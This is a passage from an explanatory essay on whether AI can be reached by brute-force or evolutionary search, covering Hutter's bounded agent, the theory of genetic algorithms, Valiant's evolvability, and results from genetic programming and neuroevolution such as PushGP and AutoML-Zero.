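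score of *p* = sum over all worlds *q* of 2^(−length of *q*) × (future reward of *p* in *q*)

The agent follows the policy with the highest score. Its definition contains no facts about cups, blocks or people, because the agent would work them out from its observations. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, some never finish, and no general method can identify all of those in advance.

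Hutter therefore designed a bounded version that tries only policies of up to *l* bits and gives each one *t* computing steps. Each policy proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep out inflated estimates, the agent first searches for proofs that policies never overestimate their reward, and discards any policy without one. Hutter showed that, judged by these estimates, the agent does at least as well as any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof.

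Each step costs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* operations. With a limit of 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters of text, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs to try. If each ran for a single operation, the cluster of 100,000 chips would need

10³⁰¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁰ per second) = 2 × 10²⁸⁰ seconds, or about 6 × 10²⁷² years

to choose one action. Doubling the speed of the cluster would pay for one extra bit, and a millionfold increase would pay for 20. If the agent could wait a year for each action, and each program ran for a million operations, the cluster could manage programs of 73 bits, or about nine characters. Turing guessed that a program for his imitation game might need 10⁹ bits. The search for proofs would take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

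Hutter wrote that he had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", but conceded that this was not a practical solution. He also pointed out that unlimited computation would not make every problem easy. It would make Newman's exhaustive chess routine practical, but surviving in nature has no exact definition, and a computer can't search for the answer until someone supplies one. Hutter suggested genetic algorithms as one possible way to choose programs more cleverly than trying them all.

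### How much computation a better method saves

Researchers rarely have to choose between complete knowledge and blind search. They usually improve a method that already works, so that it reaches the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given accuracy halves about every eight months. The ten statistical models that fitted best have a median of 7.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 17.6. Over ten years, the difference is huge:

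| Time to halve the computation | Saving over ten years |
|---|---|
| 17.6 months | about 110-fold |
| 7.8 months | about 43,000-fold |
| 1.5 months | about 10²⁴-fold |

The last row is hard to believe, and the interval mostly reflects how little the data can settle.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares hardware gains with an earlier estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for training 22,000-fold over ten years. If computers double in efficiency every two years, hardware improves 32-fold in that time and would take about 29 years to match the estimate. But based on the paper's experiments with small models, better methods may have reduced computation only 20-fold over the decade for training runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than the gain from hardware.

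The two results can both be right because the saving over older methods is modest in small training runs and grows with the amount of computation. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, this change would account for about 760-fold. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of training text.

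This complicates McCarthy's opinion that the computers of 1977 were fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer then, had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which amounts to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in a year. In training runs of about that size, the improved methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 8 to 20 compared with the older network. So someone who had thought of the transformer in 1977 could have used the Cray-1 for a year without finding out how good the idea was.

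## How does a genetic algorithm search, and when does it fail?

Hutter's bounded agent has to try every program up to a certain length, and nearly all of them are useless. A genetic algorithm tries far fewer candidates, because it makes new ones by altering and combining those that have scored well. This saves work only if candidates that resemble a good one tend to be good too. When they don't, the algorithm can be as slow as blind guessing, or much slower.

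### One generation by hand

The programmer begins by choosing an encoding, a way of writing each candidate as a string of symbols. In this example, a candidate is a string of eight bits and the fitness function counts the ones. Researchers call this test problem OneMax. A person can see that the best string is 11111111, but the algorithm receives only each candidate's score.

A genetic algorithm starts with a random population (in this example, four strings) and scores each one. The scores add up to 16, so a string that scores 3 has a 3 in 16 chance of being chosen each time the algorithm picks a parent.

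| | String | Score | Chance per pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 01101000 | 3 | 3/16 |
| B | 11010110 | 5 | 5/16 |
| C | 00100001 | 2 | 2/16 |
| D | 10111011 | 6 | 6/16 |

Suppose four picks give B, D, D and A, so C leaves no offspring. The algorithm pairs B with D and D with A, cuts both strings of each pair at the same random place, and swaps the ends. It then mutates the children by flipping each bit with probability 1/8.

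| Parents | After recombination | After mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D, cut after bit 4 | 11011011 | 11111011 | 7 |
| B and D, cut after bit 4 | 10110110 | 10110110 | 5 |
| D and A, cut after bit 2 | 10101000 | 10101001 | 4 |
| D and A, cut after bit 2 | 01111011 | 00111011 | 5 |

The children replace their parents, and the cycle starts again. The average score has risen from 4 to 5.25, and the best from 6 to 7.

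Most of the gain came from selection, since the four parents already averaged 5. Recombination added nothing to the total, because it only moves bits from one string to another. Mutation added one, but by luck. The strings had 20 ones and only 12 zeros, so the same mutation rate would, on average, have lowered the total by one. As a population improves, random changes do more harm, and selection has to remove the damage faster than mutation causes it.

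Many genetic algorithms preserve their best candidates. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes a general scheme in which parents and children compete for places in the next generation, so the best string never disappears.

### The same algorithm on different landscapes

The simplest evolutionary algorithm has one parent, one child and no recombination. It copies a string of *n* bits, flips each of the copy's bits with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. Mathematicians can work out how many evaluations this takes, where one evaluation means scoring one candidate.

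On OneMax, suppose that the string still has *s* zeros. The chance of flipping one particular zero and nothing else is at least 1/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. As *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) explains, any of the *s* zeros will do, so the chance of an improvement is at least *s*/(*en*) and the average wait is at most *en*/*s*. Adding up the waits gives

*en* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which grows like *e* × *n* × ln *n*

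For 100 bits, *e* × *n* × ln *n* is about 1,250 evaluations. With 50 zeros left, an improvement takes five or six evaluations at most, but the last zero takes about 270. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact formula, which lowers the total to about 1,070. Both totals are tiny compared with the number of possible strings, which is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

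If the fitness function instead gives a string of 100 ones a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0, the search becomes a needle-in-a-haystack problem. A string with 99 ones scores no better than a string with none, so the algorithm accepts every change until it finds the needle by chance. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) points out that this is the same as running without selection.

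*Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) gives the average time as about 1.58 × 2^*n* evaluations, or 2 × 10³⁰ for 100 bits. This is slightly worse than guessing, because more than a third of the copies have no mutations, so the algorithm retests the same string. If the cluster of 100,000 chips from the last section could test one string per operation, it would need about 127 years. Ten more bits would raise this to 130,000 years, while on OneMax they would add only about 150 evaluations.

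A fitness function can also lead the search away from the best solution. The trap function counts ones, as OneMax does, but gives the highest score to the string with no ones. The algorithm climbs to the string of all ones and then has to flip every bit at once to reach the best string, which has a probability of 1/*n*^*n*. For eight bits, that takes about 17 million tries, although there are only 256 possible strings. For 100 bits, it takes about 10²⁰⁰ tries.

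Most real problems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the score rises steadily until the last few bits, which the algorithm must flip all together to improve further. By Lehre and Oliveto's formula, crossing a gap of *m* bits just before the best string takes between *n*^*m* and *e* × *n*^*m* evaluations, where *n* is the length of the string. With 100 bits, a gap of three takes between 1 million and 2.7 million evaluations, and each extra bit in the gap multiplies that number by 100. The algorithm can therefore find ten changes quickly if each helps on its own, but it has no realistic chance if they help only together, because that would take at least 10^20 evaluations.

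These times also depend on the algorithm. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) tests one that favours candidates whose scores have been rare so far, whether good or bad. Over 3,333 runs, it solved the trap about as quickly as it solved OneMax. The method suits these problems because a string of 100 bits has only 101 possible scores. If nearly every candidate had a different score, rarity would not help the algorithm choose between them.

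### Building blocks

John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms, wanted to explain what recombination contributes. In 1975 he described populations in terms of schemas, which are patterns with some positions left open. For example, \*\*\*1\*\*1\* matches any eight-bit string with ones in the fourth and seventh places. His schema theorem gives a minimum for the number of matching strings to expect in the next generation:

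expected copies ≥ *m* × (*F* / *A*) × (1 − *c* × *d* / (*L* − 1)) × (1 − *μ*)^*k*

Here *m* is the number of strings that now match the schema, *F* is their average score, and *A* is the average score of the whole population. Strings have *L* bits, and pairs recombine with probability *c*. The schema has *k* fixed positions, and *d* is the distance between the outermost two. Each bit mutates with probability *μ*.

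In the hand-worked population, B and D match \*\*\*1\*\*1\* and have an average score of 5.5, while the population averages 4. The fixed positions are three places apart, so the minimum is

2 × (5.5 / 4) × (1 − 3/7) × (7/8)² = 1.20

The new generation actually has three matching strings. The formula gives only a minimum because it treats every cut between the fixed positions as destroying the pattern, although a cut does no harm when both parents have the pattern. Short patterns survive recombination better than long ones. The schema 1\*\*\*\*\*1\* matches the same two parents, but its fixed positions are six places apart, so its minimum is only 0.30.

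The theorem counts copies over one generation. The building-block hypothesis makes the larger claim that genetic algorithms work by finding short, high-scoring patterns and recombining them into longer and better ones. But the theorem can be true while the algorithm goes astray. *Modeling epigenetic evolutionary algorithms* (2021) reproduces a function that David Goldberg, who popularised Holland's theory, designed in 1989 to show this:

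| Last two bits | Score if the first bit is 0 | Score if the first bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 28 | 14 |
| 01 | 26 | 0 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 30 |

The best string is 111. But the four strings that begin with 0 have an average fitness of 19, compared with 11 for the four that begin with 1. Zeros also have the higher average in the second and third places. In a well-mixed population, selection therefore spreads the three patterns that make up 000 rather than those that make up 111.

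### The Royal Road

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland tried to find which features of a fitness landscape help a genetic algorithm. The simplest of their Royal Road functions divides 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. A string scores 8 points for each block that is all ones, and nothing for an unfinished block. If the building-block hypothesis was right, this function should have been ideal, because the algorithm could find blocks in different strings and recombine them.

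In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill-climbers, which work on one string and change one bit at a time. They ran each method 200 times.

| Method | Average evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers that moved only to higher scores | Never found it within 256,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
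| Hill-climber that also accepted equal scores | 6,179 |

The winning hill-climber was ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm. Unlike the other two, it accepted changes that left the score the same. Completing a block usually takes several flips, and only the last one raises the score, so a climber that requires every change to raise the score gets stuck. Accepting equal scores lets the climber keep making flips until it completes a block by chance.

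This takes about 301 evaluations for a single block. Later blocks take longer because some mutations fall inside finished blocks and are wasted. Mitchell and colleagues estimated the total as

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) = 6,549

The genetic algorithm was slower partly because of an effect called hitchhiking. When a string completed a block, its descendants soon filled much of the population. They also inherited its zeros at other positions, which displaced useful bits that other strings had found. As the strings became nearly identical, recombining them achieved very little.

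An idealised genetic algorithm shows how many evaluations recombination could save. It generates random strings, keeps every completed block it finds and combines them immediately. Mitchell and colleagues' formula gives about 700 evaluations for this method, but it requires knowing in advance which blocks to keep, and that knowledge would make the search unnecessary.

They then tried a 128-bit function with smaller rewards, so early winners took over the population more slowly. This time the genetic algorithm reached the intermediate levels faster than the hill-climber, and reached the third of four levels about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations. They called these results preliminary.

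In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the building-block hypothesis was not enough to identify the problems that suit a genetic algorithm. Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, still described the hypothesis as controversial. Uniform crossover takes each bit at random from either parent, which breaks up blocks. *Explaining Adaptation in Genetic Algorithms* (2012) notes that this method often works well, and that the hypothesis can't explain why.

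But recombination helps with some problems. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) cites a proof about finding the shortest route between every pair of points on a map. With *n* points, the simple mutate-and-keep algorithm takes time proportional to *n*⁴, while an algorithm with recombination needs at most about *n*³ × log *n*. A short route often contains other short routes, so its parts are useful in many combinations.

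### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem about search. Any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well on average, when every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates counts equally.

For example, suppose each of three candidates is either good or bad, which makes eight possible assignments. The first candidate tested is good in four of them. The second is good in two of those four and in two of the four where the first is bad. The first result therefore gives no clue about the second, so no rule for choosing what to test next can help.

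So no search method is best for every problem. If a genetic algorithm beats random guessing on some landscapes, it must do worse on others, as it does on the trap. But the theorem allows genetic algorithms to beat guessing on the problems people want to solve.

Most possible landscapes are noise. If each string of 100 bits scores either 0 or 1, describing a typical landscape takes a list of 2¹⁰⁰ scores, because no shorter rule produces them. The fitness functions that people can write down are a tiny minority. The theorem doesn't apply to Hutter's agent because the agent gives more weight to worlds that short programs can produce. A genetic algorithm relies on another kind of regularity, which is that similar strings tend to have similar scores.

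A search can exploit other regularities. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, evolved grids of bits towards a target grid. They compared uniformly random mutations with mutations weighted towards grids that a short program could produce. The weighted mutations reached patterned targets in fewer steps, as expected. But the comparison left out the most computationally demanding part of the work, which was deciding which mutations to favour.

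### What can evolve in a reasonable time

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed an exact definition of evolvability in 2009. He treated an organism as a function *r* that gives a yes or no response to *n* conditions, such as whether sugar is present, and supposed that some ideal function *f* gives the best response. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the organism's performance is

performance = sum over all situations *x* of (probability of *x*) × *f*(*x*) × *r*(*x*)

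An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. Selection can use only performance estimates from a limited number of experiences, so an improvement has to be large enough to show up in those estimates.

A class of functions is evolvable if some scheme of mutation and selection can, from any starting point and with high probability, get as close as required to any ideal function in the class. The numbers of generations, mutants per generation and experiences may grow only as fixed powers of *n* and of the accuracy required, not exponentially as in the search for a needle.

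Valiant proved that simple "and" rules are evolvable if each condition is independently true half the time. An example is "respond if *a*, *b* and *c* are all true". Parity rules, such as "respond if an odd number of *a*, *b* and *c* are true", are not evolvable. The difference shows up when an organism has only part of the rule:

| Conditions the organism uses | Performance if the ideal is an "and" rule | Performance if the ideal is a parity rule |
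|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | 0 |
| *a*, *b* | 0.75 | 0 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 |

Each correct condition improves the score under the "and" rule, but under the parity rule the organism gains nothing until it has exactly the right set. With 100 possible conditions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets. A cleverer way of mutating would not help, because the proof covers every efficient scheme that selects by such scores.

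Someone with a little over a hundred random examples of a parity problem, each labelled with its correct answer, can usually find the rule by algebra, so the problem is not hard in itself. Selection can't find it this way because it reduces all the answers to a single score. But natural selection could produce an animal that learns algebra and solves the problem during its lifetime.

### Do programs break too easily to evolve?

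Lanier thought software was a poor material for evolution. In *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he wrote that software "breaks before it bends". Small changes to DNA usually have little or no effect on the organism, so selection gets a useful signal. Programs too often crash after a small change, and an observer learns nothing from the crash.

Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, called this a "factual howler" in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*. He pointed to the homeobox genes of fruit flies, which help lay out the body. A single mutation in these genes can have drastic effects. Raymond argued that biology seems robust because most of its failures die in the womb, where nobody sees them.

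Raymond's examples show that some small genetic changes are disastrous, but Lanier had said only that this was rare. To settle how brittle programs are, someone had to count how often small changes break them.

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random changes to 22 programs by copying, deleting or swapping pieces of code. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. The researchers changed only code that the tests ran, because changes elsewhere would have made the programs look more robust than they were.

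Poor tests probably inflated the result for some of the larger programs, but four small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction still averaged 26.7%. Schulte and colleagues also checked 35 of the surviving versions of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Most of the changes were trivial, such as different spacing in the output or a repeated calculation.

Crashes were also less common than Lanier suggested. Of the altered versions of this sorting program, 84.8% ran without crashing. More versions finished with a wrong answer than crashed.

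The paper quotes estimates that about 16% of comparable mutations in fruit flies, and 30% in humans and their close relatives, have practically no effect on fitness. The measures are too different to compare directly, but they give no reason to think that programs are unusually fragile.

Harmless changes can accumulate if selection removes the harmful ones at each step. If 36.8% of changes are harmless, ten made at once leave a program intact about once in 22,000 tries. A computer that tests the program after each change and discards the failures needs about 27 tries to collect ten. Schulte and colleagues used this method to accumulate 250 harmless changes in a sorting program, much as the successful hill-climber drifted across the Royal Road.

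They also planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 harmless variants of each, without using the tests that would have revealed the bugs. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed those tests, so a small change was enough to repair the bug.

But Lanier's objection was also about gradual improvement, so harmless mutations address only part of it. Evolution also needs changes that make a program slightly better, and a pass-or-fail test can't count those. A half-written sorting routine may be as useless as an unfinished block on the Royal Road. The achievements of evolved programs are better evidence of whether programs can improve gradually than a count of harmless mutations.

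People can also design the programming language so that mutations do less damage. In Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and evolve, the instruction that adds one to a number uses the number in a default storage location unless the next symbol names another location. A mutation to that symbol changes which number the program adds one to, but doesn't stop the program from running.

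Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, tested many variations on this language, each with 200 populations in each of seven environments. Two changes substantially improved results in most environments. One let programs specify more precisely which stored numbers an instruction should use, and the other separated input from output. Most of the other changes had no consistent effect, so evolution in Avida did not depend heavily on most details of the language.

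## What have evolved programs achieved so far?

Researchers have evolved patentable designs, working neural networks and small programs that learn. But nobody has evolved a substantial piece of ordinary software from scratch, at least not before systems such as AlphaEvolve began using language models to propose the mutations.

### Friedberg's learning machine

One of the first attempts to evolve programs did worse than guessing. In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a simple computer called Herman, along with a "Teacher" that judged Herman's results and a "Learner" that changed its program. The Harvard Crimson printed his reasons in January 1958. He thought that for a machine to understand language or practise a profession, people had to either reduce the activity to an exact science or build "a machine that can do things without being told precisely how".

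The method Friedberg published that month kept alternative instructions for each place in Herman's program and favoured whichever had more often been part of a successful run. The results showed "limited success". Herman failed several hundred thousand times before its first success at one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. On some very easy problems, Herman took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have.

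When a program succeeds, it is hard to tell which instructions were responsible. Suppose a program has 20 places, each with one right and one wrong instruction to choose from, and has to answer yes or no. A program with any mistake still answers correctly half the time by luck. If one place has the right instruction and the other 19 are filled at random, those 19 are all right only one time in 524,288. Programs with that right instruction therefore succeed 50.0001% of the time, compared with 50% for programs with the wrong one. A search that relies on these success rates can be slower than guessing, because it keeps retesting instructions that were merely lucky.

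Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, compared versions that did and did not score instructions, and found signs that scoring could help. Splitting a problem into parts and solving the easier ones first also helped, though somebody still has to choose the parts. If each of two parts takes 300,000 tries, solving them separately takes 600,000 tries, while solving both at once takes about 90 billion.

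### Koza's program trees

John Koza, the computer scientist who made genetic programming popular in the 1990s, evolved populations of whole programs, representing each one as a tree. In the tree for *x* × *x* + 3, the plus sign is at the top, with one branch for *x* × *x* and another for 3. To recombine two parents, the computer picks a random point in each tree and swaps the branches below.

Suppose the target is *x*² + *x* + 1, and the fitness function adds up the errors at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a lower total is better. The computer swaps the 3 in one parent for the *x* + 1 in the other.

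| Program | Outputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1, 3, 7, 13 | 0 |
| First parent: *x* × *x* + 3 | 3, 4, 7, 12 | 4 |
| Second parent: (*x* + 1) × 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8 |
| First child: *x* × *x* + (*x* + 1) | 1, 3, 7, 13 | 0 |
| Second child: 3 × 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 16 |

This swap was lucky. Each tree can be cut at five points, including the top, and only one of the 25 possible swaps produces the right formula. Genetic programming needs large populations and many generations to find swaps like it.

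Koza collected results that he called "human-competitive", for example because they matched a patented invention. His longest run took 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes, and would have taken about 79 years on a single node. It produced two patentable inventions, both designs for controllers, which keep a quantity such as temperature or speed at the desired level. Koza expected such results to become more common and more intricate as computers became faster.

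People still had to define what made a design good. Becker and Gottschlich (2017), in *AI Programmer*, point out that people wrote the fitness functions for Koza's electronic circuits. Bryson and Ofria report that evolution also rivals human designers at controlling finless rockets and repairing software bugs, but that evolved solutions tend to be limited in complexity. A controller suits the method because it is compact and a simulator can measure small improvements in its performance.

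In 1993 Hugo de Garis, another computer scientist, began a much larger project at the ATR laboratories in Japan, which aimed to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. A genetic algorithm running on special hardware would evolve small network modules one at a time. People would then connect tens of thousands of them into a brain that could control a robot kitten.

The hardware could evolve single modules, but de Garis never produced the brain. He moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001. Even with more money, the plan would have been in trouble, because each module needed its own task and fitness function. A person specifying one module a day would need 82 years to specify 30,000. Nobody knew how to divide the work of a brain into 30,000 tasks either, and the same lack of knowledge prevents people from writing a mind by hand.

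### Yampolskiy's test

On 1 April 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy joked online that Google was laying off programmers because its software would now evolve. Some journalists took this seriously and asked him for interviews. Yampolskiy tried to find out why people don't evolve software, found no definite answer, and published his own review in 2018.

Yampolskiy set three conditions for an evolved program. It had to be nontrivial, so that an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The search had to start without an existing version of the program, although it could use software libraries. The search also had to work without human help. He found no evolved program that met all three conditions. He thought the human-competitive results were optimised solutions to particular problems, not new software.

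His main example was the system that Becker and Gottschlich built. It evolves programs in a language of eight instructions, which can move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read, print and loop. These are some of its results on an ordinary four-core computer:

| Task | Generations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a piece of text | 2,600 | 49 seconds |
| Print "hi" | 5,700 | 52 seconds |
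| Add two numbers | 92,400 | 45 minutes |
| Print "hello world" | 580,900 | 2.1 hours |
| Print "I love all humans" | 6,057,200 | 10 hours |

Yampolskiy quoted the figures for "hi" and "I love all humans", and conceded that it might be unfair to single out one unreviewed paper. He left out the better results, including a program of only 22 instructions that can reverse text it has never received before. Printing a fixed sentence is harder than reversing text in this language because the program has to reach the code for each letter by counting.

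But the search contributed little to the programs that print fixed sentences. The fitness function compares each printed character with the target, so someone had to enter "I love all humans" before the search began. For a program that chose between three replies, Becker and Gottschlich also added a bonus for using more memory cells and a penalty for reusing the same print instruction. An experienced programmer could probably write any of these programs in less than an hour, so Yampolskiy's conclusion holds for this system.

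### Why did evolved software stay small?

Yampolskiy considered ten possible explanations, and some are easy to reject. Thousands of researchers are unlikely to have all made the same programming mistake. Evolved programs can get stuck in endless loops, but Becker and Gottschlich's system stops any program that runs for too many steps. Nobody can prove that most evolved software is correct, or be sure that it does what its users wanted, but the same is true of most software that people write.

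Yampolskiy also doubted that the simulated environments were too simple, because the internet and virtual worlds are very complex. This reply is weak because a population that receives only a few test cases and a score gains nothing from the complexity of the internet. Digital organisms such as those in Avida have a somewhat richer environment.

Two of Yampolskiy's explanations are that Darwin's theory might be wrong or incomplete, and that the algorithms might represent it badly. He called the first an extraordinary claim that would require rejecting all his other explanations. The failure to evolve software is very weak evidence for it, because natural selection had billions of years and no target chosen in advance. The second is more plausible, since most evolutionary algorithms leave out nearly everything about living things except variation and selection.

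He dismissed the difficulty of writing a fitness function too quickly. He argued that human programmers also have to work from a specification, and succeed. But a programmer can reason about the specification, while selection depends on a score for partial success, which a specification rarely provides.

The remaining explanations are that there has been too little computing power and that software may be poorly suited to evolution. In a review, Yampolskiy favours the first, based on estimates of how much computation the biosphere has performed. Yet he also concludes that people don't evolve software because the space of working programs is "very large and discrete", so a search cannot reach them by small improvements. Faster computers would eventually make up for a shortage of computing power, but they would hardly help with changes that are useful only together.

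### Programming exercises

Programming exercises are one way to test these explanations. According to *TinyverseGP* (2025), critics complained for years that tests of genetic programming lacked rigour, and two shared sets of exercises were a major step forward. PSB1 (2015) has 29 problems for beginners, and PSB2 (2021) has 25 from coding competitions and programming courses.

*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) reviewed 54 papers that used PSB1. Together, they reported solutions to all but three of the benchmark's problems. But researchers usually run the search 100 times and count a problem as solved if at least one run succeeds.

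*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test of PushGP on PSB2. PushGP evolves programs in a language that people designed for the purpose. Each type of data, such as numbers or text, has its own store, and the computer skips any instruction whose inputs are missing, as Sobania and colleagues explain in their survey. Mutated programs therefore rarely crash, which avoids much of the brittleness that Lanier complained about.

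PushGP also selects parents in an unusual way, called lexicase selection. The computer puts the test cases in random order, keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then compares the survivors on the second, and so on. If one program has errors of 0, 9 and 9 on three cases and another has errors of 4, 4 and 4, selection by total error always chooses the second program, because its total is 12 rather than 18. Lexicase selection chooses the first program whenever the case it solves perfectly comes first, which happens a third of the time. The code that solves that case can therefore survive long enough for later mutations to build on it.

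Hernandez and colleagues gave PushGP 200 examples of inputs and correct outputs, but no written description of what the program should do. Each run tested up to 1.2 million programs. For comparison, they gave the language model GPT-4o both the examples and a description.

| Exercise | PushGP successes in 100 runs | GPT-4o successes in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz, a counting game | 82 | 100 |
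| Find the middle of a piece of text | 75 | 99 |
| Check the length of a tweet | 56 | 11 |
| Find the greatest common divisor | 14 | 100 |
| Put text into "camel case" | 1 | 100 |
| Reverse the longer words in a sentence | 0 | 100 |

PushGP solved 17 of the 25 problems at least once, but it solved six of those in only three runs or fewer. GPT-4o solved 18 when given both the description and the examples, and 15 when given only the examples. Together the two systems solved 23 problems, so each solved some that the other did not. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the experiment is better evidence about genetic programming than about what language models can do now.

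More computing power would help with some of the exercises. If one run in 100 succeeds, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of producing at least one solution. But 100 failed runs aren't enough to tell whether the next hundred, or the next million, would also fail.

Better selection helps too. Hernandez and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which standard lexicase selection solved 13 of the PSB2 problems, while a variant that evaluates each generation on only a sample of the test cases solved 17. PushGP used this variant without any recombination, so programs can evolve without swapping branches.

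Sobania and colleagues found in their survey that genetic programming does well when the route from input to output is simple, and worse when a problem has several parts or needs a loop. They recommend giving programs credit for solving parts of a problem. This suggests that fitness functions and the shape of the fitness landscape are at least part of the difficulty. To reverse the longer words in a sentence, for instance, a program has to find the words, measure them, reverse the longer ones and put the sentence back together. A program that returns every sentence unchanged already gets some cases right, and most small changes to it would probably make it worse.

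Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, compared published results for genetic programming with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on a language model. Copilot solved 24 problems in PSB1 and 15 in PSB2. The best kinds of genetic programming each solved 25 in PSB1, and all kinds combined solved 17 in PSB2. The scores are close, but Copilot had at most ten tries at each problem, while the evolved results came from many papers with about 100 runs per experiment. Evolution also took too long to be practical for working programmers, and the evolved code was often bloated and hard to understand.

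It also needed many correct examples. PSB2 has a pool of a million examples for each problem, and somebody almost certainly needed a working program to calculate the answers. That is fine for a test, but in ordinary use, the person who wants the software doesn't have a working program yet. The exercises also don't overturn Yampolskiy's conclusion, because an experienced programmer could solve most of them in well under an hour.

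### Evolving networks and learning methods

Yampolskiy made an exception for neural networks. He thought evolving their designs and settings remained a strong possibility for creating general intelligence. This approach, called neuroevolution, has produced more impressive results than evolving software has.

| Method | What people supplied | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | The network's inputs and outputs, a scored task, and rules for adding units and connections | The wiring and weights of small networks |
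| Evolved image-network designs | Layers that experts had designed, labelled images, and gradient descent to train each candidate | Ways of arranging the layers |
| AutoML-Zero | Basic mathematical operations, an outline with three parts, and labelled images | Short programs that learn from examples |

NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, starts with networks that have no units between input and output. Mutations gradually add connections and units. A new unit goes into the middle of an existing connection, with weights that leave the network's behaviour almost unchanged, so the mutation rarely does much damage. NEAT also numbers every new connection so that, when two networks recombine, the computer can match the parts that came from the same mutation.

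New structures often need time to become useful. NEAT therefore groups similar networks and makes them compete mainly within their group. In one test, a network had to balance two poles on a moving cart without receiving their speeds. NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations on average to solve this, while the best earlier method needed about 169,000. The resulting networks were tiny by modern standards, and each was good at one task.

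Later researchers evolved the layout of image-classifying networks, trained each one's weights by gradient descent, and used the candidate's accuracy as its fitness. In 2018 a Google team used this method to design AmoebaNet-A, which correctly classified 83.9% of the pictures in a standard test, a record at the time.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) were less impressed by such searches in *AutoML-Zero*, although Real had led the work on AmoebaNet. People had filled the search spaces with so many good designs that random search often did nearly as well as more advanced methods. Much of the credit therefore belonged to the experts who had designed the layers.

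AutoML-Zero was an attempt to remove most of this help. Its programs have three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the correct answer. In the main experiments, all three parts start empty. The computer picks a few programs at random, copies the best and mutates the copy, then removes the oldest program from the population. A mutation can add or remove an instruction, change what an instruction works on, or replace a whole part with random instructions. The complete set has 65 operations, most no harder than school mathematics.

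Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs were. On the simple problem of fitting a straight line, only about one random program in 10 million did as well as a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search here, and its advantage grew on harder problems. Yampolskiy had compared progress in genetic programming to what random search might achieve with more computing power. AutoML-Zero is good evidence that evolution can do much better than random search.

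They then ran the search on data labelled by a small neural network. When there was one network to imitate, the evolved program contained that network's weights. When there were 100 different networks, no single set of weights would work, so a successful program had to learn new weights for each one. The search produced a program that did this by backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent in layered networks.

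This result was less independent than it sounds. In a milder version of what Turing called cheating, the researchers allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the length of each part to match a known solution.

The next experiment gave the search fewer hints. It could choose from 58 operations for predicting and learning, and its programs could vary in length. The programs had to tell two kinds of small picture apart, such as cats and trucks. Ten thousand processes ran for about five days, each testing between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second, for a total of roughly 10¹³ programs or more. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a two-layer network that people had designed. On the final test, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for a simpler method.

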